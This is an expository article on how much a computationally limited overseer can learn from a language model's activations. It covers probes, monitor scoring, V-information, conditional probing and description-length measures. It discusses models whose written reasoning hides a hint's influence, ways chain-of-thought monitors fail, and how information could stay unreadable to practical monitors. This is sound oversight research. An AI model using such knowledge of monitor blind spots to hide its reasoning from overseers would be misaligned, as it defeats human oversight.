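# Computational limits on what a bounded overseer can extract from model internals

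## Probes, monitors and the information inside a model

An *overseer* is anyone responsible for checking an AI model, such as a developer or an outside auditor. An overseer can read the text the model produces and, with access to the network, can also read the numbers it computes while producing that text. These numbers are exact and plentiful, but they come with no explanation of what they mean. What an overseer can learn from them depends on what they contain and on the computing power, data and skill available for reading them.

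A model's text alone can fail to show why it gave an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model picks B, the answer doesn't show whether the hint changed its choice or it would have picked B anyway. The model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many current models produce before a final answer, may not show this either, because it can contain an argument for B with no mention of the expert.

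Mirtaheri and Belkin also ran each model on the same question without the hint. They labelled a response "motivated" if the hint had changed the answer to the hinted option, and "aligned" if the model gave that option both times. Then they trained a classifier to tell motivated from aligned responses using only the model's internal numbers from the hinted run. An overseer could rerun every question without the hint instead, but only if somebody knows which sentence to delete. In ordinary use, a prompt may contain dozens of things that could sway an answer.

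The labels can also miss copying. A model that would have worked out B unaided may still have copied it from the expert, yet it counts as aligned. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) use a similar set-up but compare the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint. They count the model as influenced when the hint raises that probability by more than a threshold. This method can detect influence that leaves the answer unchanged, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

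### Activations and probes

The program that reads a model's text or internal numbers and flags a behaviour is a *monitor*, and the model under scrutiny is the *monitored model*. Most current language models are transformers. They handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and process it through a stack of *layers*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel called the residual stream. At each token position the stream holds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Every layer adds the output of an attention module, which mainly brings in information from other positions, and then the output of a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which mainly transforms what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling,

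$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the two steps. These vectors are the model's *activations*. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 of them, so an overseer has to choose where to look. Mirtaheri and Belkin read the activations just before the chain of thought begins and again at its last token, while Hong and colleagues read them at the last token of the hint.

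A *probe* is a classifier that learns to predict a property from activations while the model itself stays fixed. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

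where $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and $g$ converts the total into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property this amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the space of activations. If the "yes" activations form a ring around the "no" activations, no flat boundary will separate them. A multilayer probe, which puts one or more nonlinear stages between input and prediction, can. *Probe capacity* is the name for how rich a set of functions a probe can represent.

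Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly use another kind of nonlinear probe, the Recursive Feature Machine. It scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples, and repeatedly adjusts which directions in the space count most towards similarity.

Training a probe is much like training any other classifier. The overseer collects activations with known labels and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a penalty for bad predictions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic, uses a common procedure. It trains a separate linear probe for every layer, with ten passes through the training data, then tests the probes on held-out examples.

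That last step matters because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones, unless the examples line up in some special way. Its score on its own training data therefore means very little. Mirtaheri and Belkin put each question, with all its responses, in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not benefit from having seen the same question with a different hint. On three of their four benchmarks, this gave 3,200 questions for training and 800 for testing. They used a fifth of the training data to choose among settings. For two of their three kinds of hint, they also dropped any response whose chain of thought contained words such as "hint" or "expert", which left the responses whose text showed the least sign of the hint.

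### Scoring a probe

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are motivated. A probe flags 40 of the 50 and mistakenly flags 95 of the other 950. Its *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are right, is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

*Balanced accuracy* avoids this absurdity by giving the two groups equal weight. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, writes it for a monitor $M$ that either blocks or approves:

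$$\text{BA}(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_1(M = \text{block}) + P_0(M = \text{approve})\right].$$

Here $P_1$ is the distribution of cases with a violation and $P_0$ the distribution of clean ones. The probe in the example scores (80% + 90%)/2 = 85%, and the monitor that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Most probes output a score, and the overseer raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motivated response scores higher than a randomly chosen non-motivated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy measures how many alarms are false. In the example, 95 of the 135 alarms are false.

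*Cross-entropy* grades the probabilities themselves. For each example, take the probability $q$ that the probe gave to the label that turned out to be true, and charge a penalty of $-\log_2 q$ bits. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, 0.5 costs exactly 1 bit, and 0.1 costs about 3.3 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average over all examples is the cross-entropy. It is the usual penalty in training, and it also connects a probe's score to the amount of information in the activations. (A related score, the *codelength*, also charges for the prediction rule itself.)

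### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $Y$ whose values $y$ have probabilities $p(y)$,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and a witness reports the result correctly nine times in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47, so it carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A report made up at random carries 0 bits, but a witness who always lies provides the full bit, because the listener can reverse the report. The definition assumes that the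 listener finds the best way to use the data, however odd it is.

No predictor of a label $Y$ from activations $X$ can have an expected cross-entropy below $H(Y|X)$, so a probe's cross-entropy gives an overseer a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. If half the responses are motivated, the labels have 1 bit of entropy, and a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits on fresh data is evidence that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about the label (give or take sampling error). A probe that stays at 1 bit shows almost nothing, because the activations may carry no information about the label or may fully determine it in a form that this probe cannot read. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) notes that cross-entropy training is commonly described as maximising mutual information. Strictly, training raises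 only the probe's estimate of the information, which itself stays constant because the model is frozen.

### What computation can add

The *data processing inequality* is a basic theorem of information theory: no computation on data can raise its mutual information with anything else. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Translating the witness's report into French, or feeding it to a supercomputer, will not make it more informative about the coin.

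For a language model with fixed weights, the prompt and the text written so far determine every activation. The inequality therefore implies that the activations cannot carry more information about any property than the text does, so by this measure there is no reason to look inside the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment is an extreme case because the models always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random. An observer with unlimited computing power and a copy of the weights could take the hinted prompt, delete the hint, simulate both runs and determine the label with certainty.

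Overseers look inside a model to save computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are close to useless to a reader without the key. Decryption adds what they call *usable information*, the part that an observer with limited computation can exploit, without adding mutual information. A model's layers may similarly help an overseer by turning raw text into a form from which a simple probe can read the property of interest.

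Computer scientists usually treat an algorithm as feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, $n$. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, which is too many to finish in practice.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the output from the input, but no polynomial-time algorithm can recover a matching input from the output except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since inverting it means factoring the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography assumes that they do. If they exist, a set of numbers can fully contain information that no practical overseer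 can extract. An overseer has reason to care about this limit even without assuming that language models encrypt their reasoning.

### How an overseer can go wrong

An overseer can miss a property because the monitored activations don't contain the information. For example, when an expert's opinion comes after the question, the activations at the question's tokens are identical whichever option the expert names, because these models process text from left to right. No probe at those positions, whatever its capacity, can recover the option the expert named.

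Sometimes the information is present, but the overseer lacks the computing time to extract it, as with the encrypted messages, or lacks the necessary labelled examples or background knowledge. In other cases, the monitor could have caught the behaviour with the same resources if it had been given better weights or, for a monitor that is itself a language model, a better instruction.

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from perfect balanced accuracy along nearly the same lines, into irreducible, knowledge and utilisation parts. The knowledge part covers whatever a given class of monitors cannot express. In Xu's tests, the obstacle is a missing fact rather than a shortage of computing time. Those monitors read transcripts, but the decomposition also holds for activations because it requires only a distribution of clean observations and a distribution of violating ones. In practice an overseer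 sees a score near 50% in all of these cases, but each calls for a different remedy. If the information is absent, the overseer can read a different layer or token. If it is present but hard to extract, the overseer needs more resources or outside help. If the monitor underuses information it could extract, it needs better training.

Monitors of the chain of thought fail in the same ways. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a monitor can do better than one that sees just the prompt only if the chain of thought carries information about the model's output. This condition is not sufficient, because a chain of thought might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats on its tests.

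When the relevant information exists, Anwar and colleagues distinguish two errors a monitor can make. In an *information gap*, the monitor wrongly predicts the output that the reasoning will lead to. In an *elicitation error*, it would misjudge the property even if it had the output, for instance because a plausible excuse in the reasoning distracts it.

These failures all leave something undetected, but an overseer can also attribute to the model something that the monitor supplied. Suppose a model reads "37 × 46" and its activations hold the two numbers. A powerful enough probe could multiply them and output 1,702, and the overseer might conclude that the model had worked out the product at that layer, when the model had done no multiplication. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that are *computable from* the activations and properties that are *encoded in* them.

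The same mistake is possible in the hint case. A strong probe could recover the question from the activations and compute the correct answer. If the model chose a hinted option that was wrong, the probe could then predict that the model had probably followed the hint. This prediction would often be right, so the probe would score well without detecting any trace of the hint's influence.

Whether this matters depends on what the overseer wants. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter exists to catch dangerous behaviour, which it can do without explaining the mechanism. That seems fair as long as the filter is used on cases like those it was tested on. But a probe that is really classifying the question will give the same results even if the model becomes far more or less suggestible, and the overseer will have no warning of the change.

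A property encoded in the activations may not affect the model's behaviour, because activations can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Researchers test for this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. If the model has a second copy of the information, its behaviour may stay the same even if it uses the property.

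Increasing a probe's capacity makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely. Adding nonlinear stages to a linear probe lets it separate the ring from its centre, and so recover information that the linear probe missed. With enough stages, the probe can also do the multiplication itself, and the test score rises in either case.

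## Measuring the information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information measures the drop in uncertainty for an observer who can use any prediction rule. Xu and colleagues measure the same drop for an observer limited to a fixed set of rules. The number of bits then depends on the observer, and a claim such as "a linear probe can get 0.4 bits about the hint from this layer" has a precise meaning.

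### The predictive family

A prediction rule $f$ takes an activation $x$ and returns a probability for each label. Xu and colleagues write $f[x](y)$ for the probability of label $y$. The rule must also return probabilities when the observer sees no activation, written $f[\varnothing]$. The *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of rules the observer can use. For a linear probe, $\mathcal{V}$ contains one rule for every setting of the weights $W$ and $b$.

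The family $\mathcal{V}$ has to satisfy one condition, *optional ignorance*, which means that an observer who sees the data must be free to disregard it. Formally, if any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can output a distribution $P$, then $\mathcal{V}$ must also contain a rule that outputs $P$ for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes meet the condition because setting $W$ to zero leaves a prediction that depends only on $b$.

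### V-entropy and V-information

The *V-entropy* of $Y$ is the lowest expected penalty that the observer can achieve without the activations, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest with them:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

The penalty is the cross-entropy from the previous section. The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that rules in the family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. *V-information*, or usable information, is the difference between the two,

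$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y|X),$$

and its symbol is $I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y)$.

In the previous section's example, the loss in predicting whether a response was motivated fell from 1 bit to 0.6 bits with a probe. If no linear probe can do better, the activations hold exactly 0.4 bits of usable information for linear probes. The same 0.4 bits is only a lower bound on the mutual information.

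V-information is never negative. Optional ignorance allows the observer to ignore the activations and make the best prediction it could have made without them, so seeing them can't raise its lowest achievable loss. If the activations are independent of the label, V-information is zero.

Both terms describe the best rule in the family, which may not be the rule in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that share a predictive family and receive the same data. One makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time, yet the V-information is 1 bit for both. A high value therefore means that the overseer could run a good monitor, but the monitor it does run may still be bad.

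### Mutual information and R-squared as special cases

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. For a given activation $x$, the expected cost of a rule is the true uncertainty about $Y$ plus a penalty for the mismatch between the rule's probabilities and the true ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](Y)\right] = H(Y|X=x) + \text{KL}\left(P_{Y|x}\,\|\,f[x]\right).$$

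The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. An unrestricted observer can pick the rule that matches everywhere, which leaves only $H(Y|X)$. By the same argument, $H_\mathcal{V}(Y)$ becomes $H(Y)$.

The other familiar case involves numerical properties. Suppose the observer predicts a number $y$ with a bell curve of fixed variance ½, centred on a linear function $\phi(x)$ of the activations (with a constant term). The negative natural logarithm of that curve is $(y-\phi(x))^2$ plus a constant, so minimising the cost is ordinary least-squares regression. Without activations, the best centre is the mean of $Y$, and the expected squared error is the variance of $Y$. The constants cancel, leaving

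$$I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y) = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{MSE} = R^2\cdot\text{Var}(Y),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the best linear regression and $R^2$ is the share of variance it explains. The factor $\text{Var}(Y)$ means that the value depends on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000 and leaves $R^2$ unchanged, so anyone comparing properties on different scales should use $R^2$.

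### The exclusive-or of two bits

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. Let $a$ be 1 if the expert in the prompt favours B, and let $b$ be 1 if the model answers B. Let $Y$ be the *exclusive-or* of $a$ and $b$, which is 1 when the expert and the model disagree. If $a$ and $b$ are fair, independent bits and an observer sees both, the mutual information between what the observer sees and $Y$ is 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ together determine $Y$.

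A logistic regression, which is a linear probe for a yes-or-no label, can use none of it. It gives $Y=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = w_1a + w_2b + c$. The average of $z$ is $c + (w_1+w_2)/2$ both over the two cases with $Y=1$ and over the two cases with $Y=0$. Because the penalty is a convex function of $z$, spreading $z$ around its average can only raise the expected penalty. The observer therefore does best by predicting the same probability in all four cases, and the best such probability is 50%. Its expected penalty is 1 bit, so $I_\mathcal{V} = 1 - 1 = 0$.

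If the observer also receives the product $ab$ as a third input, it can set $z = k(a+b-2ab-\tfrac12)$. Since $Y = a + b - 2ab$, this is $k/2$ when $Y=1$ and $-k/2$ when $Y=0$. The loss is below 0.0001 bits at $k=20$ and approaches zero as $k$ grows. The observer can now use the full bit, even though $ab$ is a function of $a$ and $b$ and so adds no mutual information. A single unit in a neural network can compute $ab$ as $\max(0, a+b-1)$, since the two are equal when $a$ and $b$ are bits.

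The example also shows how much the exact family matters. A flat boundary that separates the case $a=b=0$ from the other three gets 75% of the verdicts right. An observer that could draw this boundary and attach any probability it chose to each side would have about 0.31 usable bits. Logistic regression has none because it must tie its probabilities to the distance from the boundary.

### How computation creates usable information

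Xu and colleagues put the encrypted messages of the previous section in these terms. Let $X$ be a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, let $t$ be the decryption algorithm, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of language-processing functions. The plain text and the encrypted text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic, but

$$I_\mathcal{V}(t(X)\to Y) > I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y) \approx 0.$$

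Processing data can increase the information an observer can use, but under the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) instead describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any, which differs only in wording.

Processing data can help an observer only if the observer could not have done the same processing itself. If $\mathcal{V}$ already contains every rule of the form "apply $t$, then apply a rule from $\mathcal{V}$", the observer gains nothing from receiving $t(X)$ instead of $X$. The processing done by a model's layers therefore helps an overseer limited to a linear probe, but would add little for one able to rerun the whole model.

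The choice of language-processing functions for $\mathcal{V}$ also matters, because V-information limits which functions an observer can run but does not account for how hard it is to find the best one. RSA decryption is fast with the private key, so for a fixed pair of keys, a fast program with the private key written into it can decrypt the text and identify its topic. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained all fast programs, it would include this one, and the encrypted text would count as usable even though nobody without the key could find the program.

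Usable information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is symmetric. If $h$ is a one-way function and $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything computable in polynomial time, then $I_\mathcal{V}(X\to h(X))$ is far greater than $I_\mathcal{V}(h(X)\to X)$. (Proofs of hardness for monitors, which come later, rely on similar assumptions.)

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, divide probes into decoders, which predict a property from activations, and encoders, which predict activations from a property. An overseer who wants to detect a property needs a decoder. An encoder's score can't replace a decoder's, because a property may explain a tiny share of the variation in the activations and still be easy to predict from them.

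### What happens when the family grows

Adding rules to $\mathcal{V}$ can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, with or without activations. Usable information is the best loss without activations minus the best loss with them, so it shrinks if the added rules lower the first more than the second.

Suppose 5% of responses are motivated and a family contains only four rules. One detects motivated responses perfectly from activations but outputs 50% without them. The other three always output "certainly motivated", "certainly not motivated" and "50%", respectively. A certain answer that is wrong has infinite log loss, so the best rule without activations is "50%", with a loss of 1 bit. With activations, the perfect detector has zero loss, so the usable information is 1 bit. This is absurd, because the label's entropy is only 0.29 bits. Adding a rule that always outputs 5% reduces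 both the loss without activations and the usable information to 0.29 bits.

This problem does not arise if both the small and the large family contain every constant prediction. The expected loss without the input is then the true entropy $H(Y)$ for both families, and the expected loss with the input cannot rise when the family grows. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) states that the task is at least as easy for the larger family if both can model the label distribution. Under this condition, usable information lies between zero and the mutual information, and it rises or stays level as the observer gains rules.

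Most standard probes meet this condition because they include the bias $b$. A logistic regression without it has much the same defect as the four-rule family, since the only constant prediction it can make is 50%. When a behaviour is rare, an overseer using such a probe could mistake the base rate for information in the activations.

### Estimating it from data

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information by training two models, one with the input and one with an empty input, and comparing their average penalties on held-out examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a large example of $\mathcal{V}$, the family obtained by varying all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training is not guaranteed to find the best rule in a family this large. A trained probe can't beat the best one in its family, so its held-out score tends to understate the usable information when the blind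 baseline is accurate.

V-information also reveals overfitting sooner than accuracy does. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, making ten passes through the dataset. By the tenth pass, the estimated V-information was at its lowest for all four models, while test accuracy had fallen only slightly. The probability the models gave to the correct labels had dropped well before their predictions became wrong.

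Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. Their estimate, $\hat I_\mathcal{V}$, replaces both expectations with averages over $N$ examples and picks the rules that do best on those examples. Suppose every log-probability lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then the chance that the estimate misses the true value by more than

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_\mathcal{V}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

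is at most $2\delta$.

The second term covers ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the data grow. The first covers the danger that a rule looks good on the sample by luck, and it depends on how rich the family is. Here $\mathcal{G}_\mathcal{V}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the rules in $\mathcal{V}$ produce, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is its *Rademacher complexity*:

$$\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_\mathcal{V}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i \log f[x_i](y_i)\right|\right].$$

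To compute it, we toss a fair coin for each example to set $\sigma_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$. We then find the rule whose log-probabilities best match these signs, and average the quality of the match over many rounds of tosses. A family with a single rule can barely match random signs, and its average shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, while a family that can fit anything matches them almost perfectly. The previous section's linear probe, with 4,096 inputs and 4,000 examples, can match the signs almost perfectly if its weights are free to grow, which makes the bound useless. Limiting the size of the weights restores a rate of $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times the data.

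Even the second term is large at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no label never gives a probability below 1%, and the overseer wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, that term alone is about 0.36 bits, while the label has at most 1 bit of entropy. Reducing the term to 0.05 bits takes around 520,000 examples. Real errors are usually much smaller than these worst-case guarantees, so the theorem is more useful for the trade-off it describes than for error bars. A richer family can use more of the information in the activations, but the overseer needs more data to estimate how much.

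Mutual information is harder to estimate. Xu and colleagues point out that one popular estimator can't return a value above the logarithm of the batch size, and that the variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

### What activations add to a baseline

A probe can score well by extracting information that an overseer could have obtained more easily elsewhere. For example, it might recover the question from the activations and ignore the hint. The common remedy is to train one probe on the activations and another on a simple baseline, then subtract the baseline's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* how this can fail. An English word's part of speech is usually clear from the word itself, so a baseline that sees only the word scores well. Activations that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words would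 score worse than this baseline. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues give the baseline $B$ to both probes. One receives $B$ together with the activations, and the other receives $B$ together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their penalties estimates *conditional V-information*:

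$$I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y\,|\,B) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y|B) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y|B,X).$$

Optional ignorance now has to hold for each input separately, so a probe must be able to ignore either input while using the other. A probe whose first layer has frozen random weights can't do this, because that layer mixes the two inputs.

They tried this with linear probes on RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above an initial layer that represents each word without its context. They used that initial layer as the baseline. The table gives the usable bits by both methods, calculated from the reported penalties.

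| Property | Method | Layer 4 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subtracting scores | 0.219 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech | Conditional | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | Subtracting scores | 0.841 | 0.722 |
| Grammatical relation | Conditional | 0.873 | 0.784 |

Simple subtraction suggests that a fifth of the part-of-speech information is lost between layer 4 and layer 12, but the conditional measure puts the loss at only 3%. The lost information is mostly what an observer could have learned from the word alone, while the information that depends on context stays readable through layer 12. Conditioning also narrows the gap between layers for grammatical relations, though it doesn't close it. It doesn't change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

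Their figures also indicate the rough size of the error in such estimates. For sentiment at layer 4, the probe given both inputs had a penalty of 0.549 bits, compared with 0.545 for the probe given only the activations. The true V-entropy can't rise when the observer receives more input, so the difference of 0.004 bits must come from imperfect training or from the sample.

For an overseer, the natural baseline is the model's text or some easily computed summary of it. Zhang and colleagues used the measure on text alone. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text held 0.649 usable bits for a small language model, and a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563 of them. A monitor trained on those labels could do nearly as well by looking only for offensive words. But the baseline also depends on $\mathcal{V}$. If a linear probe can recover a property from the activations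 but not from the text, the measure counts that information as added by the activations, even where a stronger observer could recover it from the text alone.

Conditional information can fall on new data even if the model's representation hasn't degraded. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The best weights depend on how much the true effect varies from study to study, which the model isn't given and has to infer. Garg probed for a quantity that depends on this variation, using the studies' known sampling errors as the baseline. When the data shifted so that sampling error dominated, the conditional gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The *headroom*, Garg's term for the most that a linear reader could have gained from the full input, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of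 the available gain both before and after the shift.

Garg also rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and the truth of statements, against what a reader could predict from the input text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The correction is good, but the headroom has to be estimated for real language models. If the researcher's predictor misses something in the full input, the estimated headroom is too small and the activations look better than they are.

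Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single examples, *pointwise V-information*:

$$\text{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g$ is the best blind rule and $g'$ the best rule with the input. Its average over all examples is the V-information. With balanced labels, a probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.85 bits on that example, and one that gives it 0.1 scores about −2.3. Negative values mark cases where the observer would have done better to ignore the input. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, some of the lowest-scoring examples turned out to have wrong labels, so an overseer could use the score to find training data that needs a second look.

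### Choosing the observer

On this account, how much the model encodes about the hint is defined only relative to a particular observer. The exclusive-or holds 0 bits for one observer and 1 bit for another, and both figures are correct.

Some researchers define encoding without reference to an observer. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of a benchmark for recognising the intentions of drones, Su and Zhang (2026) say that a representation encodes a property if their mutual information exceeds some threshold. They use "decodability" for what a given family of probes can recover. Their definition of encoding is of little use to an overseer, because under mild conditions a language model's representation of a sentence has exactly the same mutual information with any property as the sentence itself, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic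 Probing*. The previous section's multiplying probe has a counterpart in neuroscience called "decoding from the retina", in which a powerful enough reader identifies objects that the retina itself may not recognise.

The obvious objection to V-information is that the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, and therefore the number of bits, is arbitrary. A researcher who wants to report that a model encodes something can enlarge the family until the measurement supports the claim. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the study's purpose should determine how powerful the probe is. Many neuroscientists use linear readouts because they think these resemble what the next brain region can extract. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable approximation for some purposes, but point out that most steps between a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe may understate what later layers can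 use.

The complaint has less force against an overseer than against a scientist who wants to describe the model itself, because the overseer's budget determines the family of predictors. A company that checks every token of a deployed model may have only enough compute for a linear probe, while an investigator with one suspicious transcript can run a large language model over its activations for an hour. The two will get different numbers from the same activations, and each number measures the information that its observer can use. An overseer should therefore name the family before looking at the results.

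An observer's budget also includes labelled examples, which V-information leaves out. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure how efficiently an observer learns from a sample. Pimentel and Cotterell object to this and replace the family of predictors with an agent that starts from prior beliefs and updates them on $N$ labelled examples. The information available to this agent starts at zero, can go negative, and, under standard technical conditions, approaches V-information as $N$ grows. With very few examples, the activations of BERT, an early transformer, made the agent's predictions worse because the agent overfitted.

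An overseer with fifty confirmed cases of deception is much closer to that situation than to the limit. One way to account for the difficulty of learning is to use the codelength, which counts the bits needed to describe the prediction rule as well as those needed to correct its mistakes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops related measures for observers with limited computing time.

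## Measuring how hard a property is to extract

V-information is calculated using the best rule in an observer's family, however much data the observer would need to find it. Two layers could each hold 0.9 usable bits about a behaviour, even if a probe needs 50 labelled examples to learn the rule at one layer and 50,000 at the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that distinguishes such layers. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the prediction rule.

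### Sending labels with a probe

Alice has activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If each label can take $K$ values, she can always send the labels uncompressed, using $\log_2 K$ bits each, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

If Alice and Bob both hold the same probe $p$, she can do better by using short codewords for the labels that the probe considers likely. A standard result in coding theory says that the whole message then takes, to within one bit,

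$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p(y_i|x_i).$$

This is the probe's cross-entropy added up over the dataset, so a probe that predicts well also compresses well.

However, Bob doesn't have the probe, because training it takes the labels he is waiting for. If Alice could send it without counting its bits, she could train an enormous probe to memorise every label and then send nothing else. The *minimum description length* principle prevents this by adding the bits that describe the rule, here the probe, to the bits that describe the data given the rule. Voita and Titov compute this total in two ways.

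### The variational code

In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Writing out every weight to many decimal places would be very wasteful, since most of them don't need to be that precise. Instead, Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights $\theta$. After training, Alice describes the weights by a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that matter and wide for the rest. The codelength is

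$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i|x_i)}\right].$$

The first term is the description length of the rule, and the second is the description length of the labels given the rule. Training adjusts $\beta$ to minimise their sum.

Suppose the prior for one weight is uniform between −8 and 8. If the probe works only when that weight lies in a particular interval of width ¼, describing the weight takes $\log_2(16/0.25) = 6$ bits. If the probe works with any value, $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ and describing the weight takes no bits. Voita and Titov use a prior that also favors removing whole neurons during training, so the method produces a pruned probe along with the codelength.

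### The online code

The *online code*, also known as the prequential code, avoids sending weights at all. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ denotes the weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels, the codelength is

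$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_s}(y_j|x_j)}.$$

Here Alice conveys the rule through the extra bits she sends while the early probes predict poorly. If a probe can learn the rule from a few examples, the later blocks soon take few bits to send.

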